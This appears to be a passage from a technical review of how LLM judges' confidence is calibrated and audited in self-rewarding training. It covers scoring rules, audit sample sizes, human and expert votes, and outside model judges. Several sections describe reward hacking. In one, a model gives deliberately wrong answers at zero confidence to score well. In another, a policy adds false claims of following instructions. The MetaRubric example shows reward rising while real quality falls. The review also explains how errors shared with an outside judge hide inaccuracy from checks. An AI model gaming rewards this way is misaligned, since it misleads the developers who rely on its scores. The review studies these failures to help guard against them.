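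Weighting updates by confidence accounted for less than half of the gain. Without those weights, the model reached 80.7% on general reasoning, compared with 85.4% for the full method in the same experiment. Wei and colleagues call their confidence score a heuristic and don't compare it with how often the verdicts were right.

### Letting the judge call a tie

A judge could also express doubt by refusing to name a winner, but giving it permission to do so isn't enough. Landesberg let GPT-5 answer "A", "B" or "tie" on 7,000 pairs, and it almost always chose "A" or "B". But when the judge scored answers separately, two answers often got the same score.

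Stricter instructions make judges call more ties, sometimes on pairs where one answer is better. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied judges that favour answers with citations. In one set of pairs, the answer with citations was slightly more generic than the other, and GPT-5.5 preferred it 50.5% of the time. Stronger warnings to ignore citations cut this to zero. They also made judges call ties on pairs with a real difference in quality, where two human annotators had nearly always preferred the same answer. When one answer was plainly wrong, the judges still chose the correct one at least 93% of the time.

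A tie is therefore good evidence of doubt only if the judge's instructions produce ties on the pairs where people are also undecided. A self-judging loop could record such a tie as a soft label of 0.5, giving the model examples where doubt is the right response. Ordinary self-rewarding loses these examples because it drops pairs with equal scores. Neither study trained a model on its judges' ties, so the effect of ties on calibration in a loop is unknown.

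### What models learn about their own accuracy

All these methods assume that a model doubts itself more when it is more likely to be wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this assumption in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. The conditions were favourable because they trained each model on its true accuracy. They gave ten small open models multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers kept some topics out of training and used them for the test.

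Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, predictions from a probe on the models' activations had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Part of this rise may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence, but the predictions after training were clearly useful.

The researchers then compared these predictions with how concentrated each model's answers were. They call this output consistency, and for a question with $M$ options it is

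$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favourite is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

On questions similar to the training questions, the predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on several kinds of arithmetic, its predictions on a new kind had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On new medical topics, the correlation was higher with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model often predicted high accuracy on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Across all the models and datasets, predictions followed consistency more closely the further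 a question was from the training data.

Yax and colleagues conclude that errors a model makes consistently "may not be detectable from the inside". A model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and its activations may not differ between the two. On questions close to its training data, a model can learn from how often it got similar questions right, but measuring that requires an answer key. The study covers factual questions that models answered without reasoning, and it measures correlation rather than calibration. It doesn't test verdicts. Still, if training on true accuracy doesn't teach a model to doubt its consistent errors on new topics, methods that use no labels are unlikely to do so.

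### The errors that a confidence filter keeps

Suppose a judge considers each of 1,000 pairs ten times, and a filter keeps only the pairs on which at least nine of the ten verdicts agree. The counts in this table are invented.

| Majority verdict | Before filter | After filter | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, consistent | 560 | 560 | Keeps a correct label |
| Right, inconsistent | 180 | 0 | Discards a correct label |
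| Wrong, inconsistent | 120 | 0 | Removes a random error |
| Wrong, consistent | 140 | 140 | Keeps a repeated error |

The filter raises accuracy from 74% to 80% and removes nearly half the errors. The judge makes the remaining errors almost every time, so more votes or a stricter cut-off would do little to remove them. A preference for the model's own style can produce such errors. Hard labels on the remaining pairs would imply 100% confidence, 20 points above their accuracy, and the filter also removes the 300 pairs from which the model could have learned when to give lower confidence.

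Larger models may not solve the problem of errors that a model repeats across samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that these errors stay as common or become more common as models grow, while inconsistent errors become much rarer. Repeated errors would then make up a growing share of all errors. Four types of error detector struggled to find repeated errors. Adding evidence from another model's activations helped, because different models often repeat different mistakes.

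Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran a small test of a confidence filter in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and train on its own answers, five times over. They used labels to calibrate the starting model, then measured the trained model's confidence on 600 multiple-choice questions. When the model trained on the half of its answers it was most confident about, its confidence ended 4.6 points above its accuracy. When it trained on a random half, the gap was close to zero. The filter result comes from a single run and concerns answers rather than verdicts, but its direction is what we would expect from the table.

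### Holding confidence at its starting level

In the same study, Sumit and colleagues tried a more promising use of doubt, which was to keep the model's overall level of doubt constant rather than to decide which answers to trust. After each round, they chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on unlabelled questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. They tested this after several kinds of training. After one that left the model badly underconfident, the adjustment cut ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.091 achieved by a temperature fitted to labels.

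Changing the training itself also helped. Ordinary training, which used each answer twice, left confidence 4.9 points above accuracy after five rounds, while using each answer once left confidence 1.7 points below accuracy. When the researchers used each answer once and also sampled from the model's full distribution, without cutting off unlikely tokens, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat. This matches the earlier calculation for the average update with sampled labels.

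Matching the starting level of doubt works only if that level is still right. It was in this experiment, because accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. If a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fell from 80% to 60%, the same adjustment would restore its old confidence, which would now be about 20 points too high. A single temperature also can't help if the model gets worse at telling which of its answers to doubt. Over the five rounds of ordinary training, accuracy on the fifth of answers the model was most confident in fell from 87% to 80%.

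## How much does checking against known answers help?

Known answers can correct even the mistakes a model makes every time. But a reward that only counts correct verdicts still pushes the model's confidence towards certainty, which is a risk for critics like Kimi K2's that train on tasks with known answers. To improve calibration, the reward has to depend on the confidence the model reports.

### Rewarding the true probability

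Suppose a judge reports a confidence of $q$ in a verdict that has a probability $p$ of being right. An answer key then settles the matter, and the judge's reward is its squared error with a minus sign, so that smaller errors earn more. The expected reward is

$$R(q) = -p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the judge gets the highest average reward by reporting $q = p$. The slope of the average reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so training raises confidence that is too low and lowers confidence that is too high. If $p$ is 0.6, the average reward is −0.24 for reporting 0.6 and −0.40 for reporting 1.

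*Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies this idea to preference judgments. The judge states a probability for each pair, and its reward depends on one yes-or-no label per pair. If answer A wins 60% of many similar pairs, reporting 0.6 gives the highest total reward, even though no single label can show that 0.6 was right. The paper also uses the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more. The penalty for a wrong verdict at 0.99 confidence is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score.

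A model that writes its own answers could exploit the Brier reward. It could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, report a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. To prevent this, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for a correct answer:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that some reward of this form works for any bounded proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is unbounded and can fail. If it replaced the Brier score in the formula, a deliberately wrong answer would earn more than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

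A judge choosing between two given answers can't exploit the Brier score this way, because picking the less likely answer at 0.4 confidence gets the same score as picking the more likely one at 0.6. But if the same reward also trained the policy, the model might learn to write one obviously bad answer to make the comparison easy.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and separately on maths problems. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table compares their reward with the usual reward, which depends only on whether the answer is correct.

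| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

With the correctness reward, the model's accuracy and ECE on HotpotQA add up to 1, as we would expect if it stated full confidence in every answer. Its ECE still fell during training, but only because it got more answers right. Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a point. The AUROC also rose, which means the model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

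The improvement only partly carried over to other tasks. On six datasets that the HotpotQA model hadn't trained on, ECE was 0.21 with the Brier reward, compared with 0.46 for the correctness reward and 0.40 for the starting model. An error of 0.21 is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

Most of the benefit came from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate classifier, trained on labelled answers to predict which were right, did about as well on the training tasks as the model trained with the Brier reward. On maths, both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

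The derivation applies to a model's confidence in both its answers and its verdicts, but these results cover only answers, so they don't show how well the method works for verdicts.

### When a model never reports low confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. In their analysis, training pushes a model towards a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already reports it.

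Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model can report a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.3. If it reports 0.3 only 2% of the time, training pushes the model towards 0.3 about 13 times more weakly than if it reported each value half the time. Reporting 0.3 still earns more reward on average, but training may end before the model learns to report it consistently.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. ECE fell, but AUROC didn't rise. The model had shifted its confidence among a few high values until the average roughly matched its accuracy, without getting better at assigning lower confidence to wrong answers. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

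To fix this, the researchers add a round of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and they mark each attempt against an answer key. The target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 for a right answer, or between that rate and 0 for a wrong one. If 60% of attempts succeed, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average across all attempts is still 0.6. The researchers balance the training examples across these targets so that the model practises reporting low confidence as well as high. The fine-tuning improved both calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods.

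Rewards for correctness and for calibration may also push the same weights in conflicting directions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that this makes models trade accuracy for calibration, and proposes training the two separately. Damani and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it describes the best possible model, not how training reaches it. In their experiments, though, the loss of accuracy was small on the tasks used for training.

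### A frozen judge and a changing policy

A developer can also leave the judge's weights alone and correct its probabilities with a few labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether such a correction lasts while a policy trains against the judge. Their judge was a separate model with about 27 billion parameters whose weights never changed, and the policy was Qwen3-1.7B, so the policy was not judging itself.

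The judge read a maths problem and an answer, then gave the probability that the answer was correct. It saw the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results. They then adjusted the average, $s$, with two fitted numbers:

$$r = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\big)$$

Here $\text{logit}(s)$ is the log-odds of $s$. The number $a$ works like an inverse temperature, which leaves a probability of 0.50 unchanged, and $b$ shifts every probability up or down. The fit gave $a = 1.04$ and $b = -0.56$, so a raw probability of 0.80 became 0.71 and 0.50 became 0.36.

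This fit used 1,024 answers to maths problems, each labelled right or wrong and all written by four models other than the policy. After the fit, the researchers froze both numbers and used $r$ as the policy's reward for 100 training steps. They also checked all 25,600 of the policy's answers against an answer key, without showing the results to the judge or the policy.

On these answers, the judge had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077. For comparison, the researchers read next-token probabilities from the judge's original backbone, using the same prompt, averaging and labels. This ordinary readout had an ECE of 0.141 and a Brier score of 0.106. Both were too cautious on average. Throughout training, the judge's mean probability was 4 to 6 points below the policy's accuracy, and the ordinary readout's was 9 to 13 points below.

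Training with the judge's reward raised the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%. An answer-key reward gave 76.9% and a random reward 72.8%, so the judge's reward clearly helped. The ordinary readout gave 75.5%, which is too close to 76.8% to show that better calibration produced a better policy. The training method also compared answers only with other answers to the same problem, so if the judge had scored every answer 5 points too low, the errors would have cancelled.

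The researchers work for FuturixAI, which built the judge. Each training run used a single random seed. The calibration figures are based on many more observations than the policy comparison, but they come from one policy on one kind of task. On RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which test choices between answers, an ordinary reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs had better Brier scores than the judge.

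### When the correction stops working

The hard problems mentioned earlier come from a second experiment, in which the policy trained on 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge was overconfident on these problems, with an average confidence of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right, and its ECE rose to 0.11. It was still good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.89.

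The judge can become overconfident when the share of right answers falls. In the labelled set, 36% of answers were right, compared with 17% on the hard problems. If the judge's evidence were equally strong on both, a reported 0.50 should be about 0.27 on the hard problems. Likewise, the judge would be too cautious on a set where more than 36% of answers were right. That fits the first experiment, since the policy probably solved a much larger share of the full set of problems.

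Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the two numbers on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, but they haven't tested this. They did test how the original fit carried over to answers in other fields.

| Type of answer | FuturixAI judge, ECE before and after maths fit | Ordinary readout, ECE before and after maths fit |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096, 0.074 | 0.094, 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086, 0.075 | 0.199, 0.300 |
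| Graduate-level science | 0.118, 0.088 | 0.100, 0.110 |
| Code | 0.162, 0.142 | 0.211, 0.233 |

The correction fitted on maths helped FuturixAI's judge but hurt the ordinary readout in every field, so a correction that carries over for one judge can harm another. Refitting FuturixAI's judge on 100 labelled code answers lowered its ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090. This supports the proposal for hard problems but suggests that some error would remain.

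The need to recalibrate seems to depend less on the number of training steps than on what has changed. The fit from four other models still worked on a new policy, and after 100 steps of that policy's training, but it failed when the problems became much harder. A self-judging loop is a more difficult case because each update also changes the judge, so numbers fitted to the last round's judge may not suit the next one. The experiment kept the judge fixed, so it can't show how quickly such a fit would become inaccurate.

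### Judges that gather evidence

When FuturixAI's judge gave code a probability above 0.9 of being correct, the code was correct only 74% of the time. The researchers suggest that a judge that only reads code can't see it fail a hidden test. Running the code would supply that evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that use tools, lists other kinds of evidence, such as facts from a database, details from an enlarged image and records of how a program behaves in use.

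The gains are largest when there is a fact to look up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had Qwen3-8B judge its own short answers. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, its judgments were right 44% of the time from memory and 88% with web search results. On TriviaQA, they were right 71% of the time from memory and 84% with search results. Another language model produced the reference labels by comparing each answer with known ones, so the labels contain some errors, but the 44-point difference on PopQA is too large for those errors to explain.

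Search also changes judges' confidence, though not always in the desired direction. It made them less confident in 14–29% of cases. Badshah and colleagues therefore fit separate confidence cut-offs for judgments made with and without search, and the judge abstains if its confidence is still too low after searching. On one set of questions, with an error limit of 20%, the method could accept 7% of Qwen3-8B's judgments when the model relied on memory alone and 82% when it could also search.

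Using tools helps less when models predict which of two things people will like. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) let models click and type on pairs of websites before judging them. Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with users' votes rose from 65.6% to 69.1%, and GPT 5.6 Luna's didn't improve. Accuracy in judging whether a game met a specific requirement rose more, from 77.0% to 81.6%.

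Developers can also train a judge to use its tools. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used about 26,000 labelled examples to train judges to write and run code before deciding. These judges beat others that reasoned only in text by up to 7.7% on pairwise comparisons. One version learned from its own attempts instead of a stronger model's, but it kept only those that reached the known correct verdict. The paper describes this judge as improving itself, but the labels served as an external check.

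Xu and colleagues' reward doesn't depend on confidence, so it too favours certainty. Adding a Brier term would fix that without requiring more labels.

A more accurate judge doesn't guarantee a better policy either. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) built a judge that runs short programs to check things like word counts and reads the answer to assess everything else. They compared it with several judges that only read the answer. Under one training method, the most accurate of the pairwise judges they tested produced a policy whose answers included statements that they followed the instructions, but which followed them less well than the starting model. Such statements wouldn't affect a program that counts words, but that program can't check whether the prose is vivid.

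All of these studies measure accuracy, but only Badshah and colleagues also control the error rate among accepted judgments. A judge that uses tools needs a separate calibration check, because a search result or a passing test can make it more confident than the evidence justifies.

### How many verdicts to check

In an audit, a developer draws a random sample of the judge's verdicts and compares them with an answer key. Suppose the sample contains 100 verdicts given at 0.9 confidence and 90 of them are right. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/100} = 0.03$, so the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. The true rate could plausibly be 84% or 96%. In general, a margin of $d$ requires about

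$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

checked verdicts, where $p$ is the share that are right. A margin of 2 points at $p = 0.9$ takes about 860. Less confident verdicts need more checking because their outcomes vary more. At $p = 0.6$, a margin of 6 points takes about 260 verdicts and a margin of 2 points about 2,300.

These numbers apply to each level of confidence separately. If 100 verdicts are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has only ten. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an average gap of about 7 points in the bin at 0.9 by chance. Since ECE counts every gap as an error, a small audit makes a good judge look worse than it is. A small audit is more useful if it covers only one or two bands of confidence, preferably the ones that supply most of the training labels.

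A developer who wants a guarantee needs a stricter calculation. Badshah and colleagues use exact binomial limits, which remain valid for small samples. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the verdicts in a band are wrong, a developer who checks 100 of them must find no more than four errors. Five would be too many, even though the observed error rate would be only 5%. If the developer tries many cut-offs and keeps the best one, the limit has to be stricter still.

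More labels let a judge keep more of its judgments under the same error limit. With a 20% limit on HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B could keep 55% of its judgments when the cut-offs came from 200 labelled items, 70% with 500 and 74% with 1,000.

### Repeating the audit

Badshah and colleagues state that any change to the task, the judge or the model being judged requires a new calibration. They found that their cut-offs still worked three months later, after search engines had begun returning many different pages, but all the models had stayed the same. A self-judging loop changes both the judge and the policy in every round, so the natural schedule is one audit per round, after training and before the new judge labels any data. For a loop that labels 5,000 pairs a round, 100 checks would cover 2% of them.

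Some training updates the model continuously rather than in rounds. Accuracy can then collapse within a few hundred steps, so audits on a fixed schedule may miss the collapse. Developers can track average confidence, answer length and agreement between samples at every step, and run an extra audit when any of these jumps. These measures are easy to compute and need no labels, but they can't establish whether the judge is right.

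Small audits often miss gradual change. When a judge is about 90% accurate, the difference between two audits of 100 verdicts each has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the judge could lose 5 points of accuracy in a round without the audits clearly showing it. Pooling several rounds helps if the decline is steady. Frequent audits also produce false alarms. With 20 audits at the 95% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will wrongly signal a problem.

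### Keeping audited items out of training

If the judge trains on the audited pairs, it can memorize their answers. It might then be right on 99 of the 100 audited pairs but only 80% of new ones, and the audit would make a confidence of 0.99 look justified. Auditing more of the pairs it trained on wouldn't reveal the problem.

The same thing can happen less directly when a developer runs several versions of the training and keeps whichever scores best on the audit, which partly selects for luck. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, guard against this in a system that repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and tools. They use one set of tasks to find weaknesses, a second to decide which changes to keep and a third only for the final test. An audit of a judge needs a similar division, with some labels to fit the correction and others to test it. Once the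 developer has finished with the labels from an old audit, they can go into training if the next audit uses new pairs.

### Matching the audit to current outputs

An audit measures a judge's calibration only on pairs like the ones in its sample. Suppose a judge reports 0.9 confidence on every pair, and is right on 95% of pairs with a clear winner and 60% of near-ties. In the first round, 80% of pairs have a clear winner, so the judge is right 88% of the time and looks well calibrated. A few rounds later, the policy's answers have grown more alike, and only 40% of pairs have a clear winner. The judge is now right 74% of the time, although its accuracy on each kind of pair hasn't changed. An audit that reused first-round pairs would still give 88%, and checking 860 of them would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 74%.

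A fixed set of old pairs is still useful alongside a fresh sample. If the judge's results stay the same on the old pairs but get worse on the fresh sample, the new pairs are harder. If both get worse, the judge has probably changed. Harder pairs may require only a new correction to the judge's confidence, but a change in the judge may mean going back to an earlier one.

The fresh sample should also come from the pairs used in training. In many loops, each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and the judge has often overrated the top one. An audit of randomly paired answers could therefore miss the errors the policy is about to learn.

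## What can serve as a check where there is no answer key?

Some questions have no answer key, such as which of two essays is better written, which reply is kinder or which research plan is more promising. People can vote on these questions, and developers can compare a judge's confidence with the votes.

### Calibration to human votes

If 60 of 100 people prefer answer A, a calibrated judge gives A a probability of 0.6. When each vote counts as an outcome, that probability gets a Brier score of 0.24. No judge can do better, because the voters disagree.

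One vote per pair is enough to train a judge this way, as *Judging with Confidence* does with yes-or-no labels. But single votes don't show whether the judge distinguishes close pairs from clear ones. Suppose a judge reports 0.7 on every pair in a large set. Voters split 50–50 on half the pairs and 90–10 on the other half, so the answers the judge prefers get 70% of the votes overall and its confidence looks calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.21, while a judge that reported 0.5 on the close pairs and 0.9 on the clear ones would score 0.17 (lower is better).

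A second vote on each pair reveals how much room there is for improvement. If two independent voters agree on a share $a$ of the pairs, the lowest Brier score that any judge could get is

$$\frac{1-a}{2}$$

In the mixed set, two voters agree 66% of the time, so the best (lowest) possible score is 0.17. The judge scored 0.21, which would be the best possible if every pair really split 70–30, but then two voters would agree only 58% of the time. A developer can therefore work out from how often voters agree how far a judge is from the best possible score, without knowing the right answer to any pair.

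However, the majority can be wrong. Voters may prefer a longer or more flattering answer, and *Whose Gold?* found many pairs on which paid crowd workers and experts disagreed. A judge trained on crowd votes will learn these mistakes.

Human votes can still show that a judge is overconfident. Suppose 60% of voters prefer an answer with a subtle error, and the judge gives that answer a probability of 0.95. Training on the votes would lower this to 0.6. The verdict would still be wrong, but the judge's Brier score against the truth would fall from 0.90 to 0.36, and a training loop that used soft labels would reinforce the mistake much less. This only works if the voters are divided. If 95 of 100 voters miss the error, training on their votes will teach the judge to give the wrong answer a probability of about 0.95.

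### When experts disagree

Experts should miss fewer errors, but they also disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers rate 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. They also reported their confidence. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

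| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

When researchers agree only 53% of the time, the lowest possible Brier score is 0.235, and a judge that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25. Unfiltered votes like these would therefore barely distinguish a perfect judge from a useless one. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It did when a researcher was strongly confident, but that result is based on only 65 comparisons.

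The recorded discussions help explain the disagreements. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and ease of execution differently, and in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. A 60–40 split could come from any of these causes. Developers should correct misreadings before using the votes, but a difference in priorities is a good reason for a judge to report a probability of 0.6.

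For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and they used that researcher's preference as the label. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The 19 models tested ranged from 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 60% (Claude Fable 5). Every model except Fable 5 scored within the range expected from guessing.

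Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and if 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one reached 60% would be roughly even. Better evidence is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

The human figure of 77% measures how well one researcher's opinion predicts another's, so a judge can score higher. If 87% of experts favoured the same proposal in each pair, two of them would agree 77% of the time, but a judge that always picked the favourite would match 87% of the labels. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so they reflect some people's tastes more than others'. Researchers spent about six minutes rating each proposal and four discussing it, and a reader of the LessWrong post about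 *TASTE* objected that the resources were too limited for a considered opinion.

These figures measure accuracy. Calibration data would show whether the probabilities a model reports match how often it is right. If a model is right 60% of the time and reports 0.6 on every pair, a developer can see that an expert should judge the pairs instead. If it reports 0.95 with the same accuracy, the developer may train on its judgments without realizing that about 40% of them are wrong. The models in the study gave a probability for each pair, so their calibration could be checked, but the accuracy figures count only which proposal got the higher probability. With 92 pairs, the check would be rough, because the margin of error on a model's accuracy is about 10 points.

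Research proposals can also be checked by running the experiments. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight research problems and a separate coding agent ran them. The score depends on the results rather than on experts' opinions of the designs. Claude Opus 5.5 outdid the best human attempts, with an efficiency equivalent to matching their scores using 2.3 times less computing power (95% range 1.15 to 4.37).

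This result shows that a model can beat experts when their work is scored by its results, and that a model that disagrees with experts may sometimes be right. It doesn't show that the experts in TASTE were wrong, because designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals. A developer could record a judge's confidence that one proposal will work better than another, run both and score the forecast. This would take a lot of computing time, as each attempt in Sherburn's study could use up to 40 hours on a high-end AI chip. It also wouldn't help with style or values, where there is no experiment to run.

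### Matching another model's scores

Developers can replace the voters with another language model, which is far cheaper. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* trains a model to predict the scores that an external judge will give its answers. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes an answer and then predicts five scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scores the same answer. Training alternates between two phases:

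1. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers and accurate predictions. The judge's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence make up 70% of the reward. The other 30% is $(1 - e/9)^2$, where $e$ is the average gap between the predicted scores and the judge's.
2. Fine-tuning takes answers saved from the first phase and replaces the model's predictions with the judge's actual scores. The model trains only on those numbers and not on the text of the answers.

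The researchers repeated this cycle 15 times with 160 prompts. They then measured how well the model's predictions matched the scores from GPT-5.4 and from two judges not used in training. They used the same formula, $(1 - e/9)^2$, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.632 | 0.731 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.585 | 0.670 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.651 | 0.709 |

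If the gap were the same for every answer, the improvement with GPT-5.4 would mean the gap shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.3. Reinforcement learning alone, with about 5,000 prompts, reached 0.675. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 0.501 to 0.749. Each figure comes from a single training run.

A high score on this measure doesn't mean that the model is calibrated, because it predicts scores without giving a confidence level. The reward also discourages hedging. The formula puts more pressure on small errors, although the paper says that squaring puts more on large ones. The first point of error lowers the reward by 0.21, while going from four points to five lowers it by only 0.11. Suppose the judge is equally likely to give an answer 3 or 7. Predicting either earns 0.65 on average, while predicting 5 earns 0.60. The formula stops the model from always predicting a middling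 score, as the researchers intended, but it does so by rewarding a guess at one likely score over a prediction between them.

The second phase is closer to calibration training. Raising the probability of the judge's actual score is the same as using the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the model's probabilities for the ten digits could become calibrated to the judge. But the researchers chose training examples to give an even spread of scores, so the model probably learned to expect rare scores too often.

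### When the outside judge shares the model's errors

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* treats the gains when Claude and Gemini are the judges as a sign that the model learned a general notion of quality. The gains could also come from preferences that language models share. The paper acknowledges that its results may inherit the judges' biases and that it didn't measure agreement with people.

TASTE offers some evidence of a shared bias. In 18 of its pairs, both proposals answered the same research question. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often did so anyway. When they could see the question, 16 of the 19 models, including some from each of the eight developers in the study, scored below 50% on these pairs. The average across all 19 was 33%, and it rose to 47% when Baig and colleagues hid the question. Eighteen pairs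 is a small sample, but a developer who had checked one of these models against another would probably have seen them agree and found no sign of a problem.

The models also undervalued novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel. Their answers correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but at only −0.22 to 0.12 with the models' own preferences.

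Errors that a model shares with an outside judge can make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the model is wrong on 300 of 1,000 pairs, and the judge is wrong on 200 of those 300 and on 50 others. Because each pair has only two options, the model and the judge agree on the 650 pairs where both are right and the 200 where both are wrong. A developer who treated the judge's verdicts as an answer key would conclude that the model is 85% accurate, not 70%. A confidence of 0.85 would look perfectly calibrated but be 15 points too high.

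If the judge made the same number of errors independently, it and the model would agree on only 600 pairs, and the model would look less accurate than it is. A developer therefore can't use agreement with another model to measure accuracy without knowing how many errors the two share. A sample of human votes can help estimate that number.

The outside judge still helps in this example. It corrects 100 of the model's errors and introduces 50 new ones, so training on its verdicts could raise accuracy from 70% to 75%, but the 200 errors it shares with the model stay in the training data. If the judge's weights stay fixed, it also avoids the feedback loop that arises when a model trains on its own judgments.

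### Fixed panels for changing rubrics

In open-ended training, a judge often scores answers against a rubric, and some systems rewrite the rubric as they go. A rising score could mean that the answers have improved or that the rubric has become easier to satisfy. A fixed panel of people or models can help distinguish between these explanations.

Fan and Yoon (2026) show in *MetaRubric* that a panel of stronger models is a useful check even when the rubric stays the same. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in another. A panel of three stronger models graded answers to a separate set of prompts and counted a requirement as met only if all three agreed. In both runs, the training reward rose while the panel's scores fell, which shows that the reward did not track the quality of the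 answers. The panel's scores are for single answers and don't measure calibration.

This happened partly because the judges gave credit for things the answers didn't contain. For example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the requirement as met.

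Fan and Yoon tested this by having GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers to remove the content that a requirement called for. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for the requirement in 82% of the cases where it had done so before the edit, and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. When the edit removed only general statements, the figures were 93% and 95%.

Developers can create an answer key for an open-ended task by editing an answer to make it worse on one requirement. They can then check how often a judge prefers the original on that requirement and how confident the judge is. This check works only if the edit removes everything it should, and it can only test for flaws that someone has thought to create.

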